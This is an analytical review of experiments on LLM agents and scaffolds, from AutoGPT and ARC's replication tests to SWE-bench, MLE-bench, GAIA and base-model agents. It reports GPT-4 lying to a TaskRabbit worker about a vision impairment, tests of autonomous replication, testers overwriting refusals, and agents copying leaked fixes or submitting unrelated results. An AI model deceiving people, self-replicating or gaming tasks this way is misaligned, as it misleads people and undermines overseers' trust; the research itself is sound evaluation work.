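In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (June 2023), Yang, Yue and He kept the AutoGPT loop and changed the model inside it. They ran 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. They also ran 50 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million real Amazon products, where the agent has to buy the item that matches a description. For comparison, they included small models that had learned each environment from expert demonstrations.

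| System | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT loop with GPT-4 | 48.5% | 24% |
| AutoGPT loop with Claude | 8.2% | 14% |
| AutoGPT loop with GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | 12% |
| AutoGPT loop with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |
| Small model trained on demonstrations | 30.6% | 22.7% |

Such a wide spread fits poorly with Claim B, though success rates alone cannot settle whether the claim is true. Vicuna's zero in WebShop is especially weak evidence because the model failed to write its replies in the required format. Yang and colleagues also got poor results from the loop until they put one to three demonstrations of tool use into the prompt.

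False success was common on WebShop. The GPT-3.5 agent bought something in 86% of its runs, but only 14% of those purchases were right. The GPT-4 agent bought something in 68% of its runs, and 35% of those purchases were right.

### The replication tests

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, test whether the model could operate on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), ARC put the model in a simple read-execute-print loop, where it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, would earn more, set up further copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC found it ineffective, but had only early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them.

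Single steps could still look purposeful. In one test the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI warns that it cherry-picked the card's examples to illustrate particular risks. The exchange is good evidence that the model could take one apt step towards a goal somebody had given it, but little evidence of whether it could carry out the hundred steps that replication would need.

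ARC Evals, the ARC evaluation team that later became the independent organisation METR, followed this with a fuller study. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from three models (two versions of GPT-4, and Claude) and three scaffolds. They chose 12 tasks, all easier than what they call autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an agent earns money, uses it to get computing power, installs itself on new machines, and changes strategies when one fails.

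| Task | Agents that completed it | Partial completions |
|---|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Look up an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| List the ten most-read BBC stories | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| Set up an open-source language model on a rented server | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| Seven others, from counting the dogs in a picture to a simulated phishing attack | 0 of 28 runs | 0 |

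The agents completed 9 of 48 runs, all on the easiest four tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but failed at the first real obstacle. One agent ended more than half of its failed tasks in a repetitive loop. The tests ran at temperature 0, where the model always writes the most likely continuation, which may have made the loops worse. If the record already contains the same failing command five times, the model is rather likely to try it again.

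For the models of that time, these runs are the best evidence against Claim A. The agents had a goal in the prompt and working tools, but most did not behave as if they were bent on reaching it. The failures differ in kind, however. An agent that cannot debug a program may simply lack the skill. Another agent stopped looking for its login details after one guess, though it could surely have made a second. One looked for the result of Austria's 2022 presidential election, did not scroll far enough down the page, and decided to wait until the results were out. Another gave advice on how to do the task instead of doing it, which looks like a habit from training as a chat assistant. The last three look like shortfalls in goal-directedness, or at least in something other than raw ability. Kinniment and colleagues did not measure the abilities separately, so nobody can say how the other 39 runs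 divide between lack of ability and lack of goal-directedness.

The testers also supplied some of the persistence. Both GPT-4 and Claude often refused parts of the tasks on ethical grounds, and a human overseer would then replace a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with one about making a plan, and let the model continue. This was reasonable in a test of ability, but it means that the agents would have pursued their goals even less without the overseers. The simplest agent's prompt even gave it the ultimate goal to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible", but nothing in the results suggests that this made the agent dangerous. One agent, told to make sure that its own scaffold would always restart, issued a command that would have shut down the real scaffold if it had been running on that machine.

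The design can't show whether the loop or the model caused the failures, since the four agents cover only four of nine possible pairings of model and scaffold, but two comparisons are informative. The released GPT-4 completed two tasks in the simplest scaffold, which had only a command line and a place to write down reasoning, and four in a scaffold with a web browser and sub-agents. The two extra tasks were web look-ups, so the browser probably explains the gain. A pre-release GPT-4 in almost the same scaffold completed only the password task. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's further fine-tuning, which aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness and not at replication, may have made the released model a better agent. The earlier version also had a much shorter prompt, which could explain its worse results instead.

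*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes an independent attempt with another GPT-4 scaffold. The new agent completed the same four tasks and a fifth, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, which none of the four original agents had completed. It did not complete any of the harder tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues judged their agents to be far from autonomous replication, but they did not take this as reassurance about the next generation, because better scaffolds, fine-tuning or larger models could each change the result. They were right to be careful. In August 2024 OpenAI still reported 0% for GPT-4o, a later model, over 100 trials on its own replication tasks, although the model managed some of the substeps. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, scored 68% on TakeOverBench's *RepliBench*, a different set of 86 tasks that test the component skills.

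Like AutoGPT, these agents ran on post-trained models, so they can't be used to test Claim C. OpenAI's outside experts had found the GPT-4 base model too hard to work with.

### Taking Voyager apart

One of the more careful scaffolds of 2023 was *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4, with its weights unchanged, to play Minecraft, an open-ended building game with no set goal. The scaffold gives GPT-4 an overall goal, to discover as many diverse things as possible, along with the agent's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures. GPT-4 proposes the next task, then writes a small program for it. The scaffold runs the program in the game and returns any errors, and a separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded and, if it didn't, suggests a fix. After four failed rounds, the scaffold drops the task and requests another. Programs that work go into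 a skill library for reuse.

This design addresses the failures of the earlier wrappers. The separate judge is meant to catch false claims of success, and the four-round limit keeps the agent from looping endlessly.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with their own rebuild of AutoGPT, which also used GPT-4 and received the same kinds of feedback from the game. Both made iron tools in all three runs, but AutoGPT needed an average of 135 rounds of prompting and Voyager needed 21. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. Given four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, with three attempts at each, Voyager succeeded all 12 times and AutoGPT never did. When the researchers gave AutoGPT Voyager's skill library, it succeeded 4 times out of 12. It is hard to doubt that Voyager did better, but the size of the gap is somewhat suspect because each test had only three runs and AutoGPT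 was designed for text work, not games.

They then changed one part of Voyager at a time and counted the distinct items it found.

| Change to Voyager | Effect on items found |
|---|---|
| Random tasks in place of GPT-4's proposals | 93% fewer |
| No judge of whether a task succeeded | 73% fewer |
| No skill library | Progress levels off in the later stages |
| GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 for writing programs | About 82% fewer (GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many) |

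Removing a piece of the scaffold could therefore hurt about as much as switching to a weaker model, which is strong evidence that the thin loops of spring 2023 left much of GPT-4's ability unused. It is much weaker evidence for Claim B, because the two parts that mattered most, the proposer and the judge, are themselves calls to GPT-4. The model chooses what to do next whenever the scaffold calls it. When random tasks replaced those choices, the loop, the library and the judge all kept running, but an agent that normally found 63 different items would have found about four.

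## Experiments that change the scaffold and the model separately

The Voyager experiment tested the parts of one scaffold around one model, with a single swap to a weaker model for comparison. Properly separating the scaffold's contribution from the model's requires running several models in each of several scaffolds on the same tasks. Researchers can then measure the effect of changing either one while the other stays fixed. If Claim B is right, changing the weights should matter little except through ability.

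### Fixing software bugs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports from twelve real Python projects. An agent must change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. Enough teams have tried it to fill much of such a grid. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores. These are the percentages of bugs fixed with some of Anthropic's models, oldest first.

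| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | OpenHands | Anthropic's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 49.0 | 53.0 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.2 | – | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6 | 73.2 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | – | 77.6 | 80.9 |

The scaffolds differ a lot in size. mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python and leaves nearly every decision to the model, while OpenHands adds file editing, a web browser and an interactive Python session. Yet scores mostly differ less across a row, where the scaffold changes, than down a column, where the model changes. Switching SWE-agent with tools from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised its score by 24 points.

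Among the Claude models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the widest range on SWE-bench Verified, from 33.6% to 53.6%. The 33.6% entry is dated June 2024, when the model was first released, and at least some of the others used an updated version from that October, so part of the 20-point difference probably comes from the different weights. Guo and colleagues also give a range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 together, but the lower score is from Opus 4. For Opus 4.5 alone, the two open scaffolds are 0.8 points apart. Letting Opus 4.5 reason longer inside mini-SWE-agent made a bigger difference, raising its score from 74.4% to 76.8%.

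Different teams published these scores under different conditions, and the test itself has known flaws. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes these flaws. The best systems had little room left to improve on the test, and models may have seen the bugs and their fixes in training. Some bug reports contain the solution, and some hidden tests are too weak to catch a wrong fix. The copies of the projects that agents worked on also contained later commits with the fix. In 2026, OpenAI stopped using the Verified set, which it had introduced in 2024, to measure leading models.

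Leaks are a particular problem when comparing scaffolds, because a scaffold that lets the model browse the web or read a project's history may also let it look up the answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench, one leading model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

Dan and colleagues therefore repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, which left 642, and blocked all network access except to the model. They then ran each of three open-weight models in each of three scaffolds. mini-swe-agent has a single command-line tool and kills any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

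GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. The third model, Inkling, varied more between scaffolds, solving 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. Dan and colleagues analyzed 5,778 runs, each scored as solved or failed. Differences between tasks account for 32% of the variation in outcomes, differences between models for 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%. Most of the rest is unexplained because each combination was tried only once, so chance can't be separated from a good match between an agent and a task.

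The 0.3% is weak evidence that scaffolds matter little in general. All three models are strong and solved nearly everything, which leaves little variation for either factor to explain, and all three scaffolds are loops with a command line. It is more informative that the model accounted for about nine times as much of the variation as the scaffold. The scaffold had a much larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

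### A day of machine-learning engineering

A scaffold should have more opportunity to help on longer tasks. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) used MLE-bench, a set of old competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent gets the data and up to 24 hours on one graphics processor, and its predictions can earn a medal by the standards of the original human contest. Developers have built elaborate scaffolds for these competitions, with search trees, populations of competing programs and teams of specialised agents. Brilliantov and colleagues reimplemented the main ideas from these scaffolds in one codebase and added them one at a time, mostly around the open-weight model GLM 5.2.

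The first experiment varied the execution environment. In the chat version, the model received the task and a summary of the data and had to write a complete program in one reply. The scaffold ran the program, sent back any error message, and prompted the model again until it had valid predictions. In the agent version, the same model had a command line and access to the files, so it could look at the data, try out small pieces of code and fix its own mistakes. Both versions had six hours. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did much better in the agent version, by the largest margin in the study, and Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, also did better.

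The chat version already had a loop with feedback, so the gain came from letting the model decide what to do in small steps. This change to the scaffold moves decisions from the scaffold to the model. The final releases of the DeepSeek V4 models also gained more from the agent version than the preview releases did. Brilliantov and colleagues read this as a sign that fluency with tools matters more than size. If each preview shares its pretraining with the final release, as is usual, the extra gain comes from later training.

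The next experiment added search. The scaffold ran one agent session after another for 24 hours and chose which earlier solution, if any, each new session should build on. It used one of four strategies: always take the latest solution, always take the best, balance good solutions against neglected ones, or start from nothing each time. No strategy was significantly better than another. They differed by at most 2.7 percentage points in the share of human competitors the agent beat, which was less than the statistical uncertainty.

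Then they removed the search and let a single session run for the full 24 hours, with the model making all the decisions. This version, called Malena, won medals in 59.4% of the competitions, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than the four search strategies, and all four differences were significant. Part of the advantage may be that a single session can check all its attempts against the same held-back data, while separate sessions each choose their own, which makes it harder to pick the best attempt at the end. When the final attempt was chosen by the agents' own checks, Malena scored 1.9 percentile points lower than it would have with a perfect choice, and the version that started afresh each time scored 6.8 points lower.

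Adding more agents did not help either. On 14 of the harder competitions, Malena won medals in 55.7% of its runs. The rate was 45.2% when it was encouraged to delegate to helpers and 52.4% when three copies ran in parallel, but neither change was significant. When the three copies could also message each other, the rate fell to 33.3%, which was significantly worse. Even a few automatic reminders of the elapsed time lowered Malena's medal rate by about ten percentage points on the larger set of tasks.

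Last, Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published scaffolds in their original form. The table gives the percentage of runs across 30 competitions that won a medal.

| Model | Malena (single session) | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
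| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | – | 20.0 | 22.2 | – |

Gemma 4, the weakest model, is the exception. Its medal rates with the two scaffolds don't differ significantly, but it beat significantly more human competitors with MLEvolve, 42.9% on average against 32.4% with Malena. MLEvolve keeps a tree of candidate programs and uses a formula to choose which one to improve next, so the scaffold does much of the planning that Gemma seems to do badly. Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the scaffold, raising Malena's medal rate from 17.8% with Gemma to 62.5% with GLM.

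The researchers built Malena themselves, which is a reason for some suspicion, though they fixed bugs in the rival scaffolds and tried other settings for them. They also repaired four broken competitions. Kaggle's competitions are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. On NatureBench, a newer set of tasks in which an agent tries to match published scientific results, Malena and AiScientist did about equally well, and both did better than MLEvolve. The finding also fits a study, cited by Brilliantov and colleagues, of 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds, which found no significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same.

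### Where the scaffold moves the score by twenty points

Other grids give a very different impression. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered predictions, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with up to three attempts at each. One scaffold was a plain ReAct-style loop of reasoning and action. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out.

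Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where their gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5's gap on those questions was only 6 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 17.

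Two problems make the 28-point gap hard to interpret. Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the evaluation software could not read, which cut short many of Opus's runs in the two structured scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14. Excluding them may also overstate how well the structured scaffolds performed, if the questions that triggered the error were harder than average. The plain loop also had different tools, with a web browser but no search tool or text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with the plain loop therefore mixes the effects of structure and tools. Opus gained about equally from both structured scaffolds even though their structures are quite different, which makes structure a less convincing explanation and suggests that the tools they share may be responsible.

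CORE-Bench produced an even larger gap. In each task, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper, without instructions for running them, and must obtain a particular result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected the benchmark and ran three models in three scaffolds each on 39 tasks. Each model ran in two open-source scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, and in its developer's own scaffold, which was Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.4. Reasoning settings varied a little between combinations of model and scaffold.

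| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4, so how good it is depends on the model. Nadgir and colleagues read the records to find out why. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 took 56% of its answers from looking at a picture of a graph, compared with only 1% in Codex. Looking at the graph works well after the code has run cleanly, but about half of the answers read this way were wrong when the agent had first abandoned the original code. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the program from scratch. Codex produced direct fixes in 82% of cases and CORE-Agent in 49%.

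Such differences can exist even when the overall scores are equal. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both open-source scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each pairing of model and scaffold ran only once per task, so some of those differences must be due to chance.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, has a public leaderboard to which anyone can submit a scaffold. Among the 20 models there that had run in at least three scaffolds, Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. Some models scored higher in another scaffold than in their developer's own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's command-line agent and 80.2% in TongAgents. However, the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of entries, and entrants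 have an incentive to tune their scaffolds to the leaderboard's tasks.

### Successive models in similar loops

METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests successive models in loops that change much less than the models do. For each model, it estimates a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes about half the time. The horizon has risen steeply over the years while the loops have stayed broadly alike, so the loops are unlikely to explain the rise.

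METR's loops are not identical, however. According to Starace, its researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others, and they regard their figures as reasonable lower bounds. Uneven tuning could distort comparisons between two models, but it is a poor explanation for a trend across many models unless the tuning effort also rose steadily with each release.

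Guo and colleagues' Terminal-Bench data show the same pattern with named scaffolds. In Terminus 2, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, GPT-5 scored 49.6%, GPT-5.2 scored 62.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2%. Both scaffolds may have changed between tests, but the updates would have to be remarkably effective to explain gains of about 30 points.

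Changing the scaffold also tends to preserve the ranking of the models. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the scaffold shifted the scores but the ranking stayed fairly stable. CORE-Agent's results with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 suggest that the ranking can still change.

### Access, planning and control

A scaffold may mainly give a model access to actions and feedback, which would explain most of these results. On this reading, once a model has a command line, files and the output of its commands, more access adds little, and planning built into the scaffold helps only models that plan badly.

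The access half is well supported. Letting the model run its own code had the largest effect that Brilliantov and colleagues measured. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds that all had a command line, and these performed about the same with two of the three models. Performance varied far more between the scaffolds in the GAIA study, which also had different tools.

The planning half is weaker. Gemma did better when MLEvolve planned for it, but small models do not always benefit from extra structure. *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which fits on a single consumer graphics card, on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The scaffold used the model in three roles. One copy condensed the history, one chose the actions, and one corrected the code without seeing the history, so that it would not repeat the same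 mistakes. The scaffold raised the success rate from 5.4% to 8.9% at full precision, and from 3.0% to 5.9% when the model was compressed to fit a longer history into memory.

That is 10 tasks instead of 5, and 15 instead of 9, so either gain could be due to chance. The errors are more informative. In the compressed version, failures from calling an app with the wrong parameters fell from 29 to 15, while failures of reasoning or planning rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues argue that the scaffold removed mechanical mistakes and exposed the planning problems behind them. On the hardest tasks, the full scaffold solved nothing in either version. In Starace's results, extra planning hurt a weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered only 22.6% of the easier GAIA questions when it had to write a plan first, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold.

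The difference may come from where the planning happens. MLEvolve's formula chooses the next step for Gemma, whereas the GAIA scaffold made Haiku write the plan itself. A model that plans poorly can benefit from a plan supplied from outside, but probably not from being told to plan.

Structure can also matter for strong models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.0% of the harder GAIA questions when it planned first and then acted, but 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater, using identical tools. Rodionov (2026) provides the most direct evidence in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. Rodionov ran Codex with GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6-sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort, on a set of mazes, tasks from Terminal-Bench, and ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to work out.

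Rodionov changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small program then automatically resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary. The agent got no new facts or tools and no human help. Its score on ARC-AGI-3, which compares its efficiency with that of people, rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four configurations. Scores also rose in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, but hardly changed on Terminal-Bench.

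In a second, even simpler change, Rodionov had the program reset after a loss, which the description of the games already told the agent to do. This closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap to a scaffold built specially for ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, an agent may not reliably apply a rule in its prompt, even when the model is strong.

These results are the best support for Claim B in any of the grids, since a program that restates the goal and prompts the agent to continue does something like pursuing the goal on the agent's behalf. But the effect is modest, and the better scores took more tokens. Rodionov could not tell whether the control helped or the agent just did more computing.

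*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar lapses. In data-analysis tasks, agents often judged a predictive model by its accuracy on its training data, although the underlying language model had the knowledge to test it properly. In software tasks, agents often committed their changes before submitting, which left an empty answer for the grader. Adding one check before submission raised the success rate by over 2%. ReCreate uses a second agent to find such lapses in the records and edit the scaffold accordingly. With the same model, gpt-5-mini, the resulting scaffolds did better than human-designed ones in all four domains tested.

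So besides access, a scaffold gives a strong model rules for when to check its work, when to start again, and when to continue after a pause. These small rules seem to help strong models more often than elaborate search or teams of agents do.

### A thin loop is still a loop

A defender of Claim B can object that none of these experiments removes the loop. mini-SWE-agent's 100 lines still run the model's commands and return the results, which is all the claim requires. Guo and colleagues list some scores as "model only" on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, where GPT-4o rises from 13.1% in that condition to 54.6% in the best scaffold. But a model cannot click a link without a program to do it, so even those baselines must contain a simple loop.

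A loop is necessary, as the objection says, because a model without one can only write text. But the weights are necessary too, so this doesn't show that the loop matters more. Claim B requires the loop to be sufficient, so that any capable model inside it would pursue the goal about equally well. The grids are only indirect evidence against that, because they measure success rather than persistence. The agents in the grids, like those of 2023, ran on post-trained models, so Claim C remains untested.

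A system with little agency can fix bugs as well as one that decides what to do next, provided that a programmer has already worked out the steps. Agentless, a scaffold for fixing bugs, follows a fixed sequence: find the faulty code, write a repair, check it. SWE-agent lets the model choose its own steps. In Guo and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o fixed 38.8% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs in Agentless and 23.2% in SWE-agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless reached 50.8% and SWE-agent with tools 49.0%.

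The records of individual runs are more informative about persistence than the scores are. In Dan and colleagues' grid, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one with the same model and scaffold. When these agents failed, they had usually kept working and seldom given up early. In Nadgir and colleagues' records, agents gave up without an answer five times in OpenCode, twice in CORE-Agent, and never in Claude Code or Codex, which suggests that the scaffold or its fit with the model also affects persistence.

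Malena's 24-hour sessions are weaker evidence of persistence than they look, because whenever the model ended its turn early, the scaffold told it how much time was left and prompted it to continue. The pacing of the work is better evidence. Brilliantov and colleagues gave a stripped-down Malena different time limits in otherwise nearly identical prompts, this time using the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro. After the same number of hours, runs with different limits had reached quite different scores, so the agent seems to have adjusted its approach to the time it had, even though the scaffold contained no plan for doing this.

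One CORE-Bench task comes close to a controlled test of persistence. The agent had to rerun a paper's classification program and report its score, but in the CORE-Agent scaffold the links to the data pointed to the wrong place. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. In the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 replaced the broken links and ran the program. GPT-5.4 probably had the skill to do this too, because in both of its other scaffolds it found and fixed a more obscure crash in the same task. Both models ran in the same loop, so the difference came from the weights or from chance, since each ran only once.

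## Experiments on models never trained to act

Claim C needs a test on a model not trained to follow instructions or use tools. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reported an early one in *ReAct*, about half a year before AutoGPT. They put PaLM-540B, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, into a loop without changing its weights. Google had trained PaLM only to predict text, before records of language-model agents could have been common on the web.

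The prompt began with one or two worked examples, in which a person had solved a similar task and typed out some thoughts between the actions. The new task followed, and the model continued the text. When the model wrote an action, the program carried it out and added the result to the text. A thought, such as that a desk lamp is probably on a desk, changed nothing in the environment but stayed in the text and influenced what the model wrote next. In one failing run, a person edited two of the model's thoughts, and the run then succeeded.

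Yao and colleagues tested ReAct in ALFWorld, a household simulation, and WebShop, a shopping simulation. They compared it with the same prompts with the written thoughts removed, and with systems that other researchers had trained on each environment. Yang and colleagues later tested AutoGPT in the same two simulations.

| System | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM with thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 71% | 40.0% |
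| PaLM with actions only | 45% | 30.1% |
| Systems trained on expert demonstrations | 37% | 29.1% |
| Human experts | – | 59.6% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several attempts. ReAct averaged 57% over six prompts, and its worst prompt reached 48%. GPT-4 also scored about 48% in the AutoGPT loop the following year, although OpenAI had post-trained it. The trained system that ReAct beat on ALFWorld had learned from 100,000 expert runs for each type of chore.

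The worked examples probably account for much of this. They showed the same type of chore as the test, so the model saw how to find a mug, heat it and put it down, and then had to do something similar with another object. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that the success comes from the similarity between the examples and the task rather than from alternating thoughts with actions. Even replacing words with synonyms could worsen the results. If that is right, ReAct is decent evidence that a predictor can adapt a demonstrated plan to a new room, but poor evidence that it can produce a plan nobody has demonstrated.

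When Yao and colleagues had PaLM answer questions by searching Wikipedia, it also often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They suspected this happened because they always took the model's most likely continuation, as ARC Evals did. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 scored 78% on ALFWorld, compared with 71% for PaLM, but the models differ in other ways, so the tuning may not explain the gap.

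### Fixing a bug by continuing a log

In the years that followed, researchers mostly tested the agent skills of base models without letting them act. *APTBench* (2025) turned records of agent runs into multiple-choice and fill-in questions, because base models often struggle to follow instructions and keep to a format. Such a test can measure whether a model recognises a good next step, but not whether it would take a long series of them.

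Qin and colleagues replaced the questions with real runs. Their method, ASAP, presents the whole task as a log for the model to continue. Each step has a heading for thinking, some free text, and a command between two tags. Once the command is complete, the program stops the model, runs the command, pastes in the output and lets the model continue, for up to 30 steps. If the model starts repeating itself, the program adds one hint to try a different approach, and ends the run if the repetition returns. If the model tries to submit before changing any source file, the program adds one hint that it should edit at least one, but never writes an edit itself.

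They gave six open-weight base models eight tries at every task in SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research agents that have to search for their answers. The table gives the percentage of tries that succeeded and, in the last column, how many of the 500 SWE-bench bugs each model fixed on all eight tries.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus | Fixed every time (SWE-agent) |
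|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 16 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 0 |

Two of these base models did clearly better than GPT-4o, a post-trained model from 2024 that fixed 23.2% of the same bugs in SWE-agent. The two are newer and had help that GPT-4o did not. Still, models like these do not need instruction tuning to work on a codebase.

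The wrapper made a large difference through its log format, not by supplying goals. On a sample of 100 bugs, Qin and colleagues tried four ways of writing the log. Qwen3.5-35B fixed 4.3% of the bugs when the whole log had to be in JSON, a strict data format, and 33.0% when free text alternated with tagged commands. The same change raised MiMo's rate from 14.7% to 42.0%. Qin and colleagues think the mixed format works because it resembles the shell logs and structured documents that models see in pretraining. A base model that fails in an ordinary scaffold may therefore be failing to handle the log format.

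Each run began with three steps that a post-trained model had taken on the same bug, but the models kept most of their scores without them. Qwen3.5-35B fixed 33% of the sample with all three steps and 24% with none, while MiMo fixed 42% and 28%. Replacing the openings with a fresh set from another model changed the scores by at most three points. Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because longer openings sometimes revealed part of the correct fix.

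So roughly a quarter to a third of the success depended on the opening. Some of that is navigation, since the opening may list the project's files or open a relevant one. Some of it may be the effect janus noticed, that a text that starts competently tends to continue that way. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

Qin and colleagues checked 24,000 runs for attempts to find the published fix online, and 17 appeared to contain one. This check doesn't show whether a model had read the fix during pretraining, a known weakness of SWE-bench Verified that matters here because text predictors are good at continuing memorised text.

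### Agent records in the pretraining data

A bigger difficulty for Claim C is that these base models may already have learned to predict agents. Qin and colleagues could test this with nine copies of their own 30-billion-parameter model, saved during its five-stage pretraining.

The model fixed 10.15% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs per try at the end of the second stage and 27.30% at the end of the third. The last two stages together added only about three more points. The third stage was the first to include records resembling agent runs, but it also trained the model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000. Bug-fixing logs get long, and the second-stage model had to read beyond the length it had trained on, so either change could account for much of the third-stage gain.

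The model appears to have learned the tool interface before it learned to do much with it. During the second stage, which added question-and-answer and instruction-following text, the share of tool calls that were valid rose from 80% to 97%, but only 36% of runs at the end of that stage produced a usable patch. After the third stage, 64% did, and the model tested its work more often and fell into repetitive loops less often.

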